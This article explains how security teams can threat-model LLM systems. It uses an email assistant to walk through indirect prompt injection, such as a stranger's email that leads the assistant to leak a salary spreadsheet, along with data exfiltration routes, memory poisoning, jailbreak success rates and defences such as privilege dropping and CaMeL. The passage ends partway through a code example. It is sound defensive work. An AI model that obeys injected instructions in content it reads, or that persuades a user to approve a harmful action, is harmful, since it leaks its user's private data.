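# How cybersecurity professionals can move from deterministic threat models to statistical risk models for AI systems

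## What security professionals already do, and what a language model changes

Threat modelling is the practice of examining a system's design, ideally before anyone builds it, to work out what an attacker could do to it and how to stop them. The resulting threat model is a structured account of what needs protecting, who might attack it, how, and what the defenders do about it. Security teams developed the practice on software whose behaviour they could specify, test and patch. They now have to apply it to systems that contain a large language model (LLM), a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). An LLM is a stochastic component, meaning that its output can vary for the same input and that nobody can fully specify it in advance. Its developers can make a given failure rarer, but so far they have not been able to rule one out.

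Security engineers are used to fixing a bug, writing a test and moving on once it passes. But if they test an LLM a hundred times and see no failure, the next run may still fail, and an attacker can keep rephrasing a prompt until one does. A passing test is therefore no longer enough, and practitioners disagree about what to do instead.

### Threat modelling on ordinary software

*Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, describes the method that Microsoft built into its development process. A team starts from the assets, the things of value. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* includes credit card data and medical images among them, as well as customer trust and system availability.

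Then the team draws a data-flow diagram. Circles stand for processes (running code), parallel lines for data stores such as files and databases, arrows for data in motion, and rectangles for "interactors" (people and outside systems). A dotted line marks each trust boundary, where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one and need to be checked.

Security professionals do much of their threat modeling while drawing a diagram of the system. In an example from Hernan and colleagues, a fictional company called Fabrikam collects accounting files from its sales staff's laptops and analyses them on a central server. The first diagram shows data flowing into the analysis database but nobody reading it. Someone must read it, and a threat model that omits that person will miss whatever they could do. The second diagram adds the reader and reduces the laptops to plain boxes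 outside the boundary, because an attacker doesn't have to use the software Fabrikam installed on them.

Once the diagram is finished, the team asks what could go wrong at each element, using a checklist of six kinds of threat whose initials spell STRIDE: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A process can face all six. Data flows and data stores can face tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and interactors can face spoofing and repudiation. Microsoft recommends the checklist to novices but warns that it does not replace thinking like an attacker.

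Each threat then becomes a work item with a fix and a test, and the team repeats the process until it can accept the remaining risk. The test is part of the assurance, the evidence and argument that a system is secure enough for its use. It works as evidence because ordinary code that passes today will normally pass tomorrow unless someone changes something.

### The email assistant

Suppose an email assistant reads incoming mail, searches the user's files and sends replies. Anyone who can email the user is outside the trust boundary. The user, two data stores (the mailbox and the user's files) and two processes are inside it. The processes are the assistant's code, which is ordinary software, and the LLM that the code calls.

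A message from a stranger crosses the boundary into the mailbox. When the user asks for help with it, the code pastes the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's message into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns more text, which may include an answer for the user and a request, in an agreed format, to run a tool. The request might be to search files for "March invoice" or to send a reply to a given address. The code runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. Eventually a reply goes out across the boundary.

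| STRIDE category | Meaning | An instance in the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | A stranger's message carries the name of the user's manager |
| Tampering | Changing data without authority | Someone edits a document in a shared folder that the assistant searches |
| Repudiation | Acting, then denying it | The user disowns a reply that the assistant sent, and no log settles the matter |
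| Information disclosure | Leaking data to the wrong party | A reply to a stranger contains text from a private file |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading the system | Thousands of long messages use up the assistant's budget for model calls |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | A stranger's message sets off a file search that only the user should be able to start |

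Ordinary engineering handles much of that table. Mail servers can authenticate senders, logs can record who approved what, and a rate limit deals with the flood. It is harder to stop a stranger from setting off a file search. Suppose the stranger's message ends with a line asking the assistant to find the latest salary spreadsheet and paste it into the reply. This is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is called indirect when the text arrives in content that the model processes, as it does here. If the assistant complies, nobody has stolen a password and no permission check has failed, because the assistant is allowed to search files and send replies.

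The trust boundary on the diagram runs between the stranger and the mailbox. But the model receives the stranger's words and the developer's as one stretch of text, so there is no place to draw a boundary between them.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Most security professionals have met SQL injection, which looks similar. It exploits programs that build queries in SQL, the language for querying databases, by joining strings. Suppose a webmail page finds messages by sender, and its code builds the query from `SELECT * FROM messages WHERE sender = '`, whatever the visitor types, and a closing quote mark. A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` makes the condition true for every row, so the page returns the whole table.

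A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer sends the database a query with a placeholder for the sender's name. The database works out the query's structure from that alone and receives the visitor's text separately, as a value to compare with a column. No input can become an instruction, so nobody has to test a million inputs to that query.

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the centre's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this experience misleads people. He had noticed many colleagues with a web background treating the two attacks as the same kind of problem. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, so a fix for SQL injection can enforce that difference, but an LLM only predicts the next token. In his example, a recruiter uses an LLM to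 score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV instructing the model to approve it for interview. The model may well approve it, because the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's line are both just text that changes the probability of each possible next token.

Developers can defend a model by running a detector over incoming text, training the model to prioritise its developer's instructions, or marking untrusted passages so that the model mistakes them for instructions less often. David C objects that all of these try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. A detector or a specially trained model is a probabilistic safeguard that misses some attacks, because it is itself a model or part of one. He is most wary of filters for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly.

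He proposes a different comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can normally fix such a program, for instance by making it check whose request it is carrying out. He calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", for which no such fix exists. System owners therefore have to plan for residual risk, the risk left after all safeguards are in place. He puts the most emphasis on deterministic controls, which are safeguards that ordinary code enforces the same way every time. He also accepts that an LLM may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

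For email, David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that processes a party's text should drop to that party's privileges. The rule is simple but restrictive. A stranger has no right to search the user's files, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email could not search them either, yet the product is mainly for answering outside mail with the help of those files. Architectures that separate data from instructions outside the model can restore some of this function.

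David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, though he doesn't prove that nobody can. His history of SQL injection is discouraging because that flaw was slow to decline even though it has a complete fix. Attackers were using it in the 1990s, the attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made them rare.

### Three properties that share one name

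Engineers often explain this by saying that LLMs are nondeterministic. This conflates three properties: randomness in how a model picks its tokens, unpredictable changes in output when the input is reworded slightly, and the lack of a boundary between data and instructions. The popular remedy, setting the model's temperature to zero, addresses only the randomness.

At each step a model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

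$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature. If two candidate tokens score 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%, and a temperature of 0.5 gives them 88% and 12%. As *T* approaches zero, the leading token's probability approaches 100%. At zero, the software picks the token with the highest score, which in theory removes the randomness.

In practice, a language model at temperature zero often gives different answers to the same prompt. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers varied because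 computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens score almost equally, those digits determine which one the model picks. Thinking Machines rewrote the routines so that server load no longer affected the results, and all thousand answers came out identical. The rewritten routines were slower. In a test with a smaller model, work that took 26 seconds by default took 42 with the faster of two repeatable versions.

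A customer who rents a model cannot make that repair. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts to two of Anthropic's commercial models, ten times each at temperature zero. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 did not let users set the temperature. The security firm Trail of Bits points out in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) that behaviour also changes when the provider updates the model, whatever the temperature.

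Even if the repair works and the same input always gives the same output, a tester still learns very little about the next input. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests while keeping their meaning, and ran Claude Opus 4.5 on them at temperature zero. The most damaging word-level change (typos, stray spaces and the like) lowered its accuracy by about 6.5 points, averaged over the tests. The most damaging paraphrase lowered it by under half a point. Few people would have guessed this from how humans read, and a team that tests only sensible rewordings would miss it.

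In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three models a table of gene statistics and asked for a ranked list of twenty genes, using two prompts meant to be equivalent. Each model's answers barely changed over ten repeats of the same prompt. But Google's Gemini 3 gave lists for the two prompts that shared only about three genes, an overlap score of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. One prompt stressed statistical significance a little more and the other effect size, so part of that shift may be a reasonable response to the wording. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same list for both prompts, but in another task in the study it was consistently wrong, and in every run it named 20 gene identifiers that were not in the table.

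Making a model repeatable would not supply the missing boundary between the developer's text and a stranger's. If the email assistant ran on a perfectly repeatable model, an attacker could try messages until one brought out the salary spreadsheet, and that message would then work every time the rest of the prompt was the same. Repeatability would make the attack more dependable, though it would also help the defender by letting an investigator replay the incident exactly.

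Monteuuis and colleagues' results for a related attack fit this. They also tested jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Raising the target model's temperature from 0 to 1 during evaluation changed the success rate by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction, which doesn't support the idea that a low temperature is a defence. The targets were open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with fairly light safety training, so the exact figure may not carry over to the strongest commercial systems.

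Vando, in *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, goes further and calls determinism irrelevant, because a prompt lacks the defined meanings that a correct compiler must preserve when it translates a programming language. Trail of Bits treats determinism as the property that compilers have and LLMs lack, but its best example supports Vando. The firm's author asked leading models from three vendors to translate a C function that adds one to a number into Python. All three returned the same code, and it changed the function's meaning. C doesn't define what happens when the number outgrows its storage, while Python produces a larger number. "Irrelevant" is too strong for security work, where being able to replay an incident is valuable, but Vando better explains why guarantees are missing.

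### Security was never wholly deterministic

Security professionals already dealt with uncertainty before LLMs. In cryptography, engineers routinely accept small probabilities of failure. An attacker has about a 3 in 10³⁹ chance of guessing a 128-bit key on the first try. Software that generates RSA keys commonly checks its prime numbers with the Miller–Rabin test, which can wrongly pass a composite number with a probability of at most one in four per round, so programmers run more rounds until the bound is small enough. ML-KEM, the key-exchange method that the US standards institute NIST adopted in 2024 to withstand quantum computers, can fail even between two honest parties, with a probability below 2⁻¹³⁸.

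Spam filters are more like the email assistant. Many of them estimate from a message's words how likely it is to be junk, and an administrator sets a threshold that balances missed spam against legitimate mail that gets blocked. Spammers rewrite their messages to score below it. People tolerate this because a missed message usually causes only a few seconds of annoyance. When the assistant reads the mail that passes the same filter, a missed message can cause it to leak the salary spreadsheet.

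Security teams that can't patch everything at once also use probabilities to decide what to patch first. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), run by the incident-response association FIRST, gives each publicly catalogued vulnerability a probability that someone will exploit it within the next 30 days. If the scores are well calibrated, attackers will in that time exploit about 50 of every 1,000 vulnerabilities scored at 5%. The scores cover exploitation anywhere, so a company still has to estimate the probability for its own servers.

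The cryptographic numbers remain valid against a determined attacker because the randomness lies in a key that the defender generates and the attacker cannot see. Even these numbers assume a sound algorithm, and Hernan and colleagues note that many popular algorithms lack a proof. With an LLM, the attacker writes the input. Hernan and colleagues point out that in conventional software, a flaw with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing at random still matters, because an attacker will set up the exact conditions that trigger it. A low failure rate on everyday email is therefore poor evidence of how an LLM will handle email written to cause a failure. Hernan and colleagues also acknowledge that STRIDE does not prove that a system is secure, since components that each resist a threat may stop resisting it once combined.

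In *An age of experimentation*, a talk at the BlueHat Asia security conference in September, Thomas Dullien of OpenAI's cyber security research team extends the argument to hardware (Dullien, 2026). He argues that computers look deterministic because generations of electrical and process engineers worked to make them look that way, and he calls the result a "fragile construct". Software teams rely on this apparent determinism whenever a build pipeline tests something once to see whether it still behaves as it did last time.

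Dullien sees determinism giving way in stages. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (Mutlu, 2026) describes Rowhammer, a flaw in memory chips in which accessing some locations can flip bits in others that the program never accessed. Dullien learned from it that computers are only "average case deterministic". Spectre exploits processors' habit of working ahead by guessing what a program will do next. The processor discards the wrong guesses, but they leave small timing differences that an attacker can use to read secrets. Dullien calls this the death of temporal determinism. In his account, LLMs then bring the death of semantic determinism, the expectation that a system will do again what it did last time.

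Neither hardware problem has gone away. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes an August attack that bypassed the error correction on an NVIDIA workstation card and gave attackers full control of the host computer. Gordon's *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* (2026), published the same month, reports that MIT researchers stole a Linux system's password file through a split-second gap in a processor's protections.

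The sequence is persuasive as history but a little weaker as an argument. A flipped bit violates the specification that memory should keep what a program stored in it, so everyone agrees on what went wrong and engineers have a clear goal for the repair. No comparable specification covers what an LLM does with a stranger's email. Practitioners can still design around a part that mostly works, as Rowhammer and Spectre forced them to do, but they cannot count on the same kind of repair.

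Experienced people draw four different conclusions from this. Some think threat modelling still works if teams widen it to include the model, its data and the ways it can fail. Others want the guarantees to come from permission checks and network blocks outside the model, which hold even when an attacker controls every word the model writes. A more empirical group wants to measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal, and manage it as a number. Some developers who publish such rates already do this. People from risk management want to estimate expected loss, the average harm over a period, found by weighting each possible loss by its probability.

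## The view that threat modelling still works once it is widened

Adam Shostack, who led the design of Microsoft's threat modelling tool, builds threat modelling around four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong with it, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good job. None of them depends on the system being deterministic. In *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, a post for Shostack's consulting firm, Dandy argues that a team can therefore ask them about an LLM as well as a web application. The answers will differ, but the team doesn't need a new discipline to find them.

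The email assistant example supports this view. Anyone who traces a stranger's message through the assistant's diagram and asks what the sender could make happen is close to discovering indirect prompt injection, even without knowing how an LLM works.

In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) keeps STRIDE for the whole system and adds a second checklist for the parts that call an LLM. The checklist's letters stand for prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphisation, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. Several of these problems can arise without an attacker. For example, developers who anthropomorphise a model may expect it to obey "do not do X" because a person would. To illustrate over-reliance, Shostack describes one of his students, who called an LLM's diagram "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries, which the class had already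 discussed.

He considers prompt injection currently unsolvable and calls the best available defences "probabilistic, rather than reliable", so he doesn't promise the old level of certainty. His firm sells threat modelling courses and a new edition of his textbook, so it benefits if people keep using the method. Neither document reports a trial of the method.

### Microsoft's method, applied to the email assistant

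Microsoft's 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, describes the widened method in more detail. The method still begins with assets. A conventional list for the email assistant would include the mailbox, files, login credentials and service availability. Microsoft adds the integrity of the instructions and context in the prompt, the integrity of the system's actions, the user's safety and their trust in the output.

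For the assistant, integrity of instructions means that only the developer and the user direct the model. Integrity of actions means that every search and reply serves something the user asked for. Trust matters because the user will read the assistant's summary instead of the long thread, so a false summary does harm even if no data leaks. Microsoft thinks teams often under-protect assets like trust and correctness because those assets are abstract.

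The team then decides what the system must never do, whatever the benefit. These limits are most useful when ordinary code can check them. For example, code can check "After opening a private file, never send a message outside the company until the user approves it" by recording that the assistant has opened a private file and looking at the recipient's address. It can't check "Never leak confidential information", because no program can reliably recognise a paraphrased secret. The team might also forbid the assistant to delete mail or change forwarding rules, and not build tools for either.

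Next, the diagram should show the system as it actually runs. Microsoft treats the prompt-assembly pipeline, the code that gathers text from different places and joins it into a prompt, as a security boundary. A traditional diagram would hide this code inside a single circle. The team needs to show the code in detail and list its inputs, because it is the last place where ordinary software can still track who supplied which words.

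| Text in the assistant's prompt | Who can influence it |
|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | The company's developers |
| User's request | The user |
| Incoming message and attachments | Anyone who has the user's address |
| Results of a file search | Anyone who can edit a file that the search covers |
| Notes saved from earlier conversations | Everyone above, because the model wrote the notes after reading their text |

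The last row is easy to miss. If the assistant saves a short note about each thread, an instruction from a stranger's email could end up in that note and enter a prompt the next week, when the user is asking about something else and the prompt doesn't include the email itself. Microsoft finds that AI systems are more likely to fail in such gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries.

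The team also needs to decide whom it is defending against. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) separates attackers by what they can reach. The stranger who emails the assistant is what the survey calls an "external-content adversary", who controls material the model will later read but may never log in. Others can tamper with the model or a plug-in before the company installs it, or have inside access to logs and settings.

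Microsoft wants the same threat model to cover both attacks and accidents. Users may overestimate the system, use it for something its designers didn't intend, or accept wrong answers because the design makes errors hard to spot. STRIDE has no category for such accidents. For example, if the assistant drafts a reply with the wrong contract date and the user sends it, the company may lose money even though there was no attack.

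Finally, every threat gets a planned response, including the unlikely ones. (Microsoft also objects to ranking threats by impact multiplied by likelihood.) The plan covers the design, the signs that would reveal a failure, and what the team does when it sees them. For the email assistant it might look like this:

| Threat | Response in the design | Detection and reaction |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email sets off a search of private files | Code allows only searches within folders that the user chose for this request | Logs link each search to the messages in the prompt; code suspends searching after a refused request |
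| Text in a shared document redirects a reply | Code holds any reply to a new address until the user approves it | The approval screen names the document; security staff inspect it if the user refuses |
| A saved note carries an instruction into a later conversation | Code records the source of every note and leaves strangers' text out | Staff can find and delete all notes from one source |
| A thief uses the assistant's access token for the file service | Tokens expire within minutes, and code keeps them out of logs | The file service flags calls from unfamiliar machines; staff revoke the token |
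| The user sends a draft with a wrong date | The draft shows the source sentence beside each date | Staff check a sample of drafts and track corrections |
| A model update weakens a safeguard | The team repeats its attack tests before changing versions | Alerts rise after an update; the team restores the old version |

Some of these responses make the system less useful, because approval slows down replies and narrow searches miss useful files. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, a shorter version of the method, lists added complexity, slower performance and the work of reviewing logs among the trade-offs. If the team can't defend a feature without unacceptable harm, Microsoft advises rethinking it.

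### What the catalogues add

A team that answers "what can go wrong?" from its own experience will miss attacks it has never seen, and public catalogues can fill some of the gaps. The largest discussed here is MITRE ATLAS, run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It sorts attacks on AI systems into tactics (the attacker's goal at a given stage) and techniques (how the attacker pursues it), and includes case studies and mitigations. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 edition had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. EC-Council, a certification body, later counted 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies.

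Much of ATLAS's recent growth concerns agents, AI systems that take actions through tools. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one project, and a move to monthly releases. The project also produced playbooks that defenders can use to rehearse attacks, starting with prompt injection against a company chatbot. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) compares several frameworks and rates ATLAS the most comprehensive on attacks against models and their supply chains.

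OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, keeps its catalogues much shorter. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order of the August 2026 list:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (more tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs)
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
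7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in how a system stores and looks up text by meaning)
10. Improper output handling

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) also released a list for agents, partly in response to incidents in which hidden prompts had made AI assistants leak data. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* includes "memory and context poisoning", which covers the saved-note attack above. It also includes "human-agent trust exploitation", a useful warning for anyone who relies on the user's approval, because an attacker can use the model to give the user a convincing reason to click yes.

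These catalogues give little help in estimating how often an attack works. MITRE ATLAS now labels each technique with a maturity level, meaning the level of evidence behind its use. The lowest level, "feasible", means that the technique has worked in research. A well-documented attack may still fail far more often against a particular assistant than a technique known only from one laboratory.

OWASP's ranking has a similar problem. OWASP (2026) tested its experts' views against thousands of recorded incidents. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. This may well be right, but the records would look the same if practitioners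 had overestimated the threat. Incident counts can't settle which explanation is correct while nobody knows how many attacks were attempted. One of the project's supporters finds the clearest agreement between experts and incidents on excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third.

Threat catalogues also draw practical complaints. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises the OWASP lists because they contain little about what an attack looks like and are hard to turn into controls. Dandy has seen clients spend an afternoon on a catalogue and end up mostly with threats they already knew from STRIDE.

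A field test suggests that the choice of method matters too. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, applied three methods designed for AI to a company's working system, which reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports for them. The system had ten processes, three of them with an LLM, and 27 data flows. The three methods turned up different threats, and their coverage was weak on software supply chains and on problems involving people. So a team that finishes one method can't assume it has found every threat. The researchers measured coverage against an OWASP list, so a threat missing from that list would not have counted as a gap.

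### Attack–defence trees

A threat list lists each threat separately, but attackers combine steps. An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it into the steps that lead there. An OR node requires only one of the steps below it, an AND node requires all of them, and a sequential AND (SAND) node requires all of them in a fixed order. An attack–defence tree also attaches each safeguard to the step it makes harder.

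*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) applies attack trees to a model of a hospital assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. It splits each attack path into preconditions, execution and final impact. It then scores each risk's likelihood (based on the most feasible path) and impact from 1 to 5, and multiplies the two scores.

| Risk to medical procedures | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
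|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedure | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's data affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The likelihoods reflect how much medical knowledge and technical skill an attack needs. Prompt injection got a 4 because it needs little of either. The two researchers judged the likelihoods themselves, informed by earlier literature and known deployments, and left validation by clinicians and security practitioners to future work.

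In a companion paper, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break*, tie the scores to outside data. They use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way to grade the severity of software flaws. Its third version computes exploitability, a measure of how easy a flaw is to use, as

$$E = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

The four factors are how close the attacker must be to the target (attack vector), how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a legitimate user has to do something. CVSS fixes a weight for each possible answer. An attack over the network scores 0.85 on the first factor. Low complexity scores 0.77 and high complexity 0.44. If a low-complexity network attack needs no privileges and no help from a user, the last two factors are each 0.85 and *E* is 3.89, the maximum.

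For each step in the tree, Nagaraja and Bahsi look for a similar vulnerability in public catalogues and copy its ratings. Where they find no match for an LLM attack, they adapt the ratings of a similar conventional flaw. An OR node gets the highest score among its child nodes, since the attacker picks the easiest route. AND and SAND nodes get the lowest, since the hardest step limits the attacker.

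On the prompt injection path, the attacker first has to gain control of what reaches the model, for instance by hijacking a clinician's account (2.84) or computer (3.89). This stage takes the score of the easiest option, 3.89. Injecting the prompt also scores 3.89, and so does the whole path. Impact is counted only once, at the goal. A high impact on integrity adds 3.60, and CVSS rounds the total up to 7.5 out of 10.

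The researchers then use the tree to compare defences. Hardening every precondition reduces the path's exploitability to 1.62, while putting safeguards only on the injection step reduces it to 2.22. Doing both still gives 1.62, because the path takes the lower of the two scores. They see this as a way to avoid redundant defences, though they would still have a human approve high-impact clinical actions as a last resort.

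The reductions may not mean much. To model a safeguard such as marking off untrusted text, Nagaraja and Bahsi change the injection step's complexity from low to high. This multiplies its exploitability by 0.44/0.77, or about 0.57, whether the safeguard stops half of all attacks or nearly all of them. They also give each step the complexity that most of its preconditions have, and treat a tie as high. In one of their illustrations, a defender hardens one of two alternative preconditions, which creates a tie and so raises the injection step's complexity too, although the attacker would presumably use the other precondition. Treating ties as high lowers the estimated risk, though Nagaraja and Bahsi call it conservative.

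### Two paths to the salary spreadsheet

In the hospital tree, the attacker has to gain control of the prompt channel before any injection. With the email assistant, sending a message is enough. A tree for the theft of the salary spreadsheet might have these two branches:

```
GOAL: an outsider obtains the salary spreadsheet (OR)
|
+-- Through the model (SAND)
|     1. The attacker emails an instruction to the user
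|     2. The user asks the assistant for help with the message
|        and the model requests a search for the spreadsheet
|     3. The assistant sends a reply containing its figures
|
+-- Around the model (SAND)
      1. The attacker uses a junior employee's account to read
         a log in which the assistant's code left an access token
      2. The attacker downloads the spreadsheet with the token
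```

An attacker who bypasses the model never writes a prompt, so even the best injection detector would not help. The fix is a conventional one, in which developers stop writing tokens to the log, delete those already there and add a test that fails if a token appears there again.

The path through the model has no such fix at step 2, because neither training the model nor screening mail will stop every attack. The tree does show where a deterministic control could help. Code could block searches outside the folders the user chose, or hold the reply at step 3 until the user approves it. The user might still approve a bad reply, particularly if the figures are at the bottom of a long message.

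Nagaraja and Bahsi's rules give the two paths the same score, even though the team can close one of them this afternoon and will have to manage the other for as long as it runs the assistant. The first path needs an action from the user but no privileges, and the second needs a low-level account but no action from the user. CVSS gives each of those obstacles the same weight, 0.62, so both paths have an exploitability of 2.84 and, with a high impact on confidentiality, a score of 6.5.

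### The objection that lists and scores hide uncertainty

A threat list doesn't show how sure its authors are. Ordinal scores, which rank things without measuring the distance between them, can make this worse because they look like measurements. One reader may take a likelihood score of 4 to mean a 10% chance per year, and another may take it to mean 60%. A 4 based on a thousand tests also looks the same as a 4 that two people agreed on in a meeting.

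In the hospital study, misdiagnosis scores 20 and contamination between patients scores 9, but nothing in the study supports the conclusion that the first risk is about twice as large. The order of the four risks is sound if one accepts the individual ratings. Neither likelihood nor impact ever rises going down the table, so any other numbers that kept the labels in order would rank the risks the same way. Multiplying the ratings only made the results look more precise.

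The rules for combining steps can't replace probabilities either. If an attack needs three independent steps that each work half the time, it succeeds 12.5% of the time, but taking the lowest value gives 50%. An attacker who tries two independent routes that each work 10% of the time succeeds 19% of the time, but taking the highest value gives 10%. Nagaraja and Bahsi concede much of this. Many paths in their study scored about 7.5, and they describe the scores as mainly a tool for ranking and comparison.

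Defenders of threat modelling can reply that a ranking is often all a team needs at the design stage, when there is nothing to measure yet. A team can also write the basis for each score beside it ("judgement, no tests") or give a range. More importantly, testers need a threat model to decide what to measure. Without one, a tester could send the email assistant ten thousand malicious messages, record a precise attack success rate and never learn about the token in the log.

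*STRIDE-AI* (2026) combines threat modelling with testing. Its threat model identified indirect prompt injection as a critical risk, and in a first case study, mitigation reduced the attack's success rate from 80% to 15%. Identifying the risk wasn't very impressive, since researchers had published the attack in 2023. But the team used the threat model to decide what to test, and only testing could show how often attacks still worked after mitigation.

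Shostack's fourth question, whether the team did a good job, is therefore the hardest to answer with the widened method alone. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that security professionals, who could once recommend a parameterised query, can now offer only uncertain statistical assurances. Microsoft's shorter guide suggests measuring success by, for example, whether teams pair risks with clear mitigations early and whether they learn of misuse from their logs before users report it. None of its measures shows how often an attack still succeeds.

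## The view that guarantees must come from controls outside the model

Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", thinks a secure design shouldn't depend on how often attacks get past the language model. He assumes some attacker will eventually get the model to follow their instructions, and wants ordinary code to limit what the model can do from then on.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) distrusts products that claim to detect these attacks. Vendors often advertise that their detectors catch 95% of them, which he calls a failing grade in web security. An attacker who wants the salary spreadsheet needs only one message to get through.

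David C suggests assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and asking what the worst result would be. With the email assistant, a stranger could search all the user's files and send mail in the user's name.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can make an agent that has all three, such as the email assistant, hand over its owner's data. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker can't reach the model, and without outside communication the data can't leave.

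Outside communication covers more than sending messages. When an assistant loads an image from the web, it sends a request to someone's server, and the image's address can contain stolen text. A link the user clicks can leak text in the same way. A team that removes the assistant's sending tool but lets it display web images has therefore left a way for data to get out.

Willison lists well over a dozen products in which researchers found such thefts, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. Nobody does this for users who connect tools from several suppliers, since each supplier sees only its own tool. Security reviewers can also miss the combined risk if they approve a mail reader in March and a file search in June without checking what the two can do together.

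Sending is probably the easiest capability to remove from the email assistant. It could draft replies for the user to send, though the user would then have to notice any stolen figures in a draft. But the trifecta covers only data theft. An assistant that can't send anything might still delete mail because of an instruction in a stranger's message.

### Dropping the model's privileges

The privilege-drop rule that David C passed on from Willison and Bista also covers deletion. Code could enforce it by recording who wrote each piece of text in the current prompt and offering the model only tools that every writer is allowed to use.

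A stranger can't do anything to the user's mailbox except send a message to it. So once a stranger's email is in the prompt, the assistant may write text for the user to read, but it may not search, send or delete email. It regains those privileges only when the code starts a new prompt without the stranger's words. A summary of the email is still untrusted, like the saved notes in the threat model.

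To restore the searches and replies that the rule blocks, developers have to split the work so that the model choosing the actions never receives the stranger's message.

### How CaMeL fixes the plan and tracks the data

Willison proposed such a split in 2023 as the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text. The privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's output by a name such as `$summary`, but it never receives the contents.

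In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich pointed out a flaw in this design. In their example, retold in Willison (2025), *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, a user asks an assistant to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, it may return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model will send the document there while still following its plan.

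Their own system, CaMeL, adds a way to track where each piece of data came from. It starts with the plan. The privileged model reads the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. If the user of the email assistant asks it to answer the open message from the Project A folder, the program might look like this:

```
message  = read_open_message()
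question = quarantined_model("What does the sender ask?", message)
files    = search_files(question, folder="Project A")
answer   = quarantined_model("Answer from the files", question, files)
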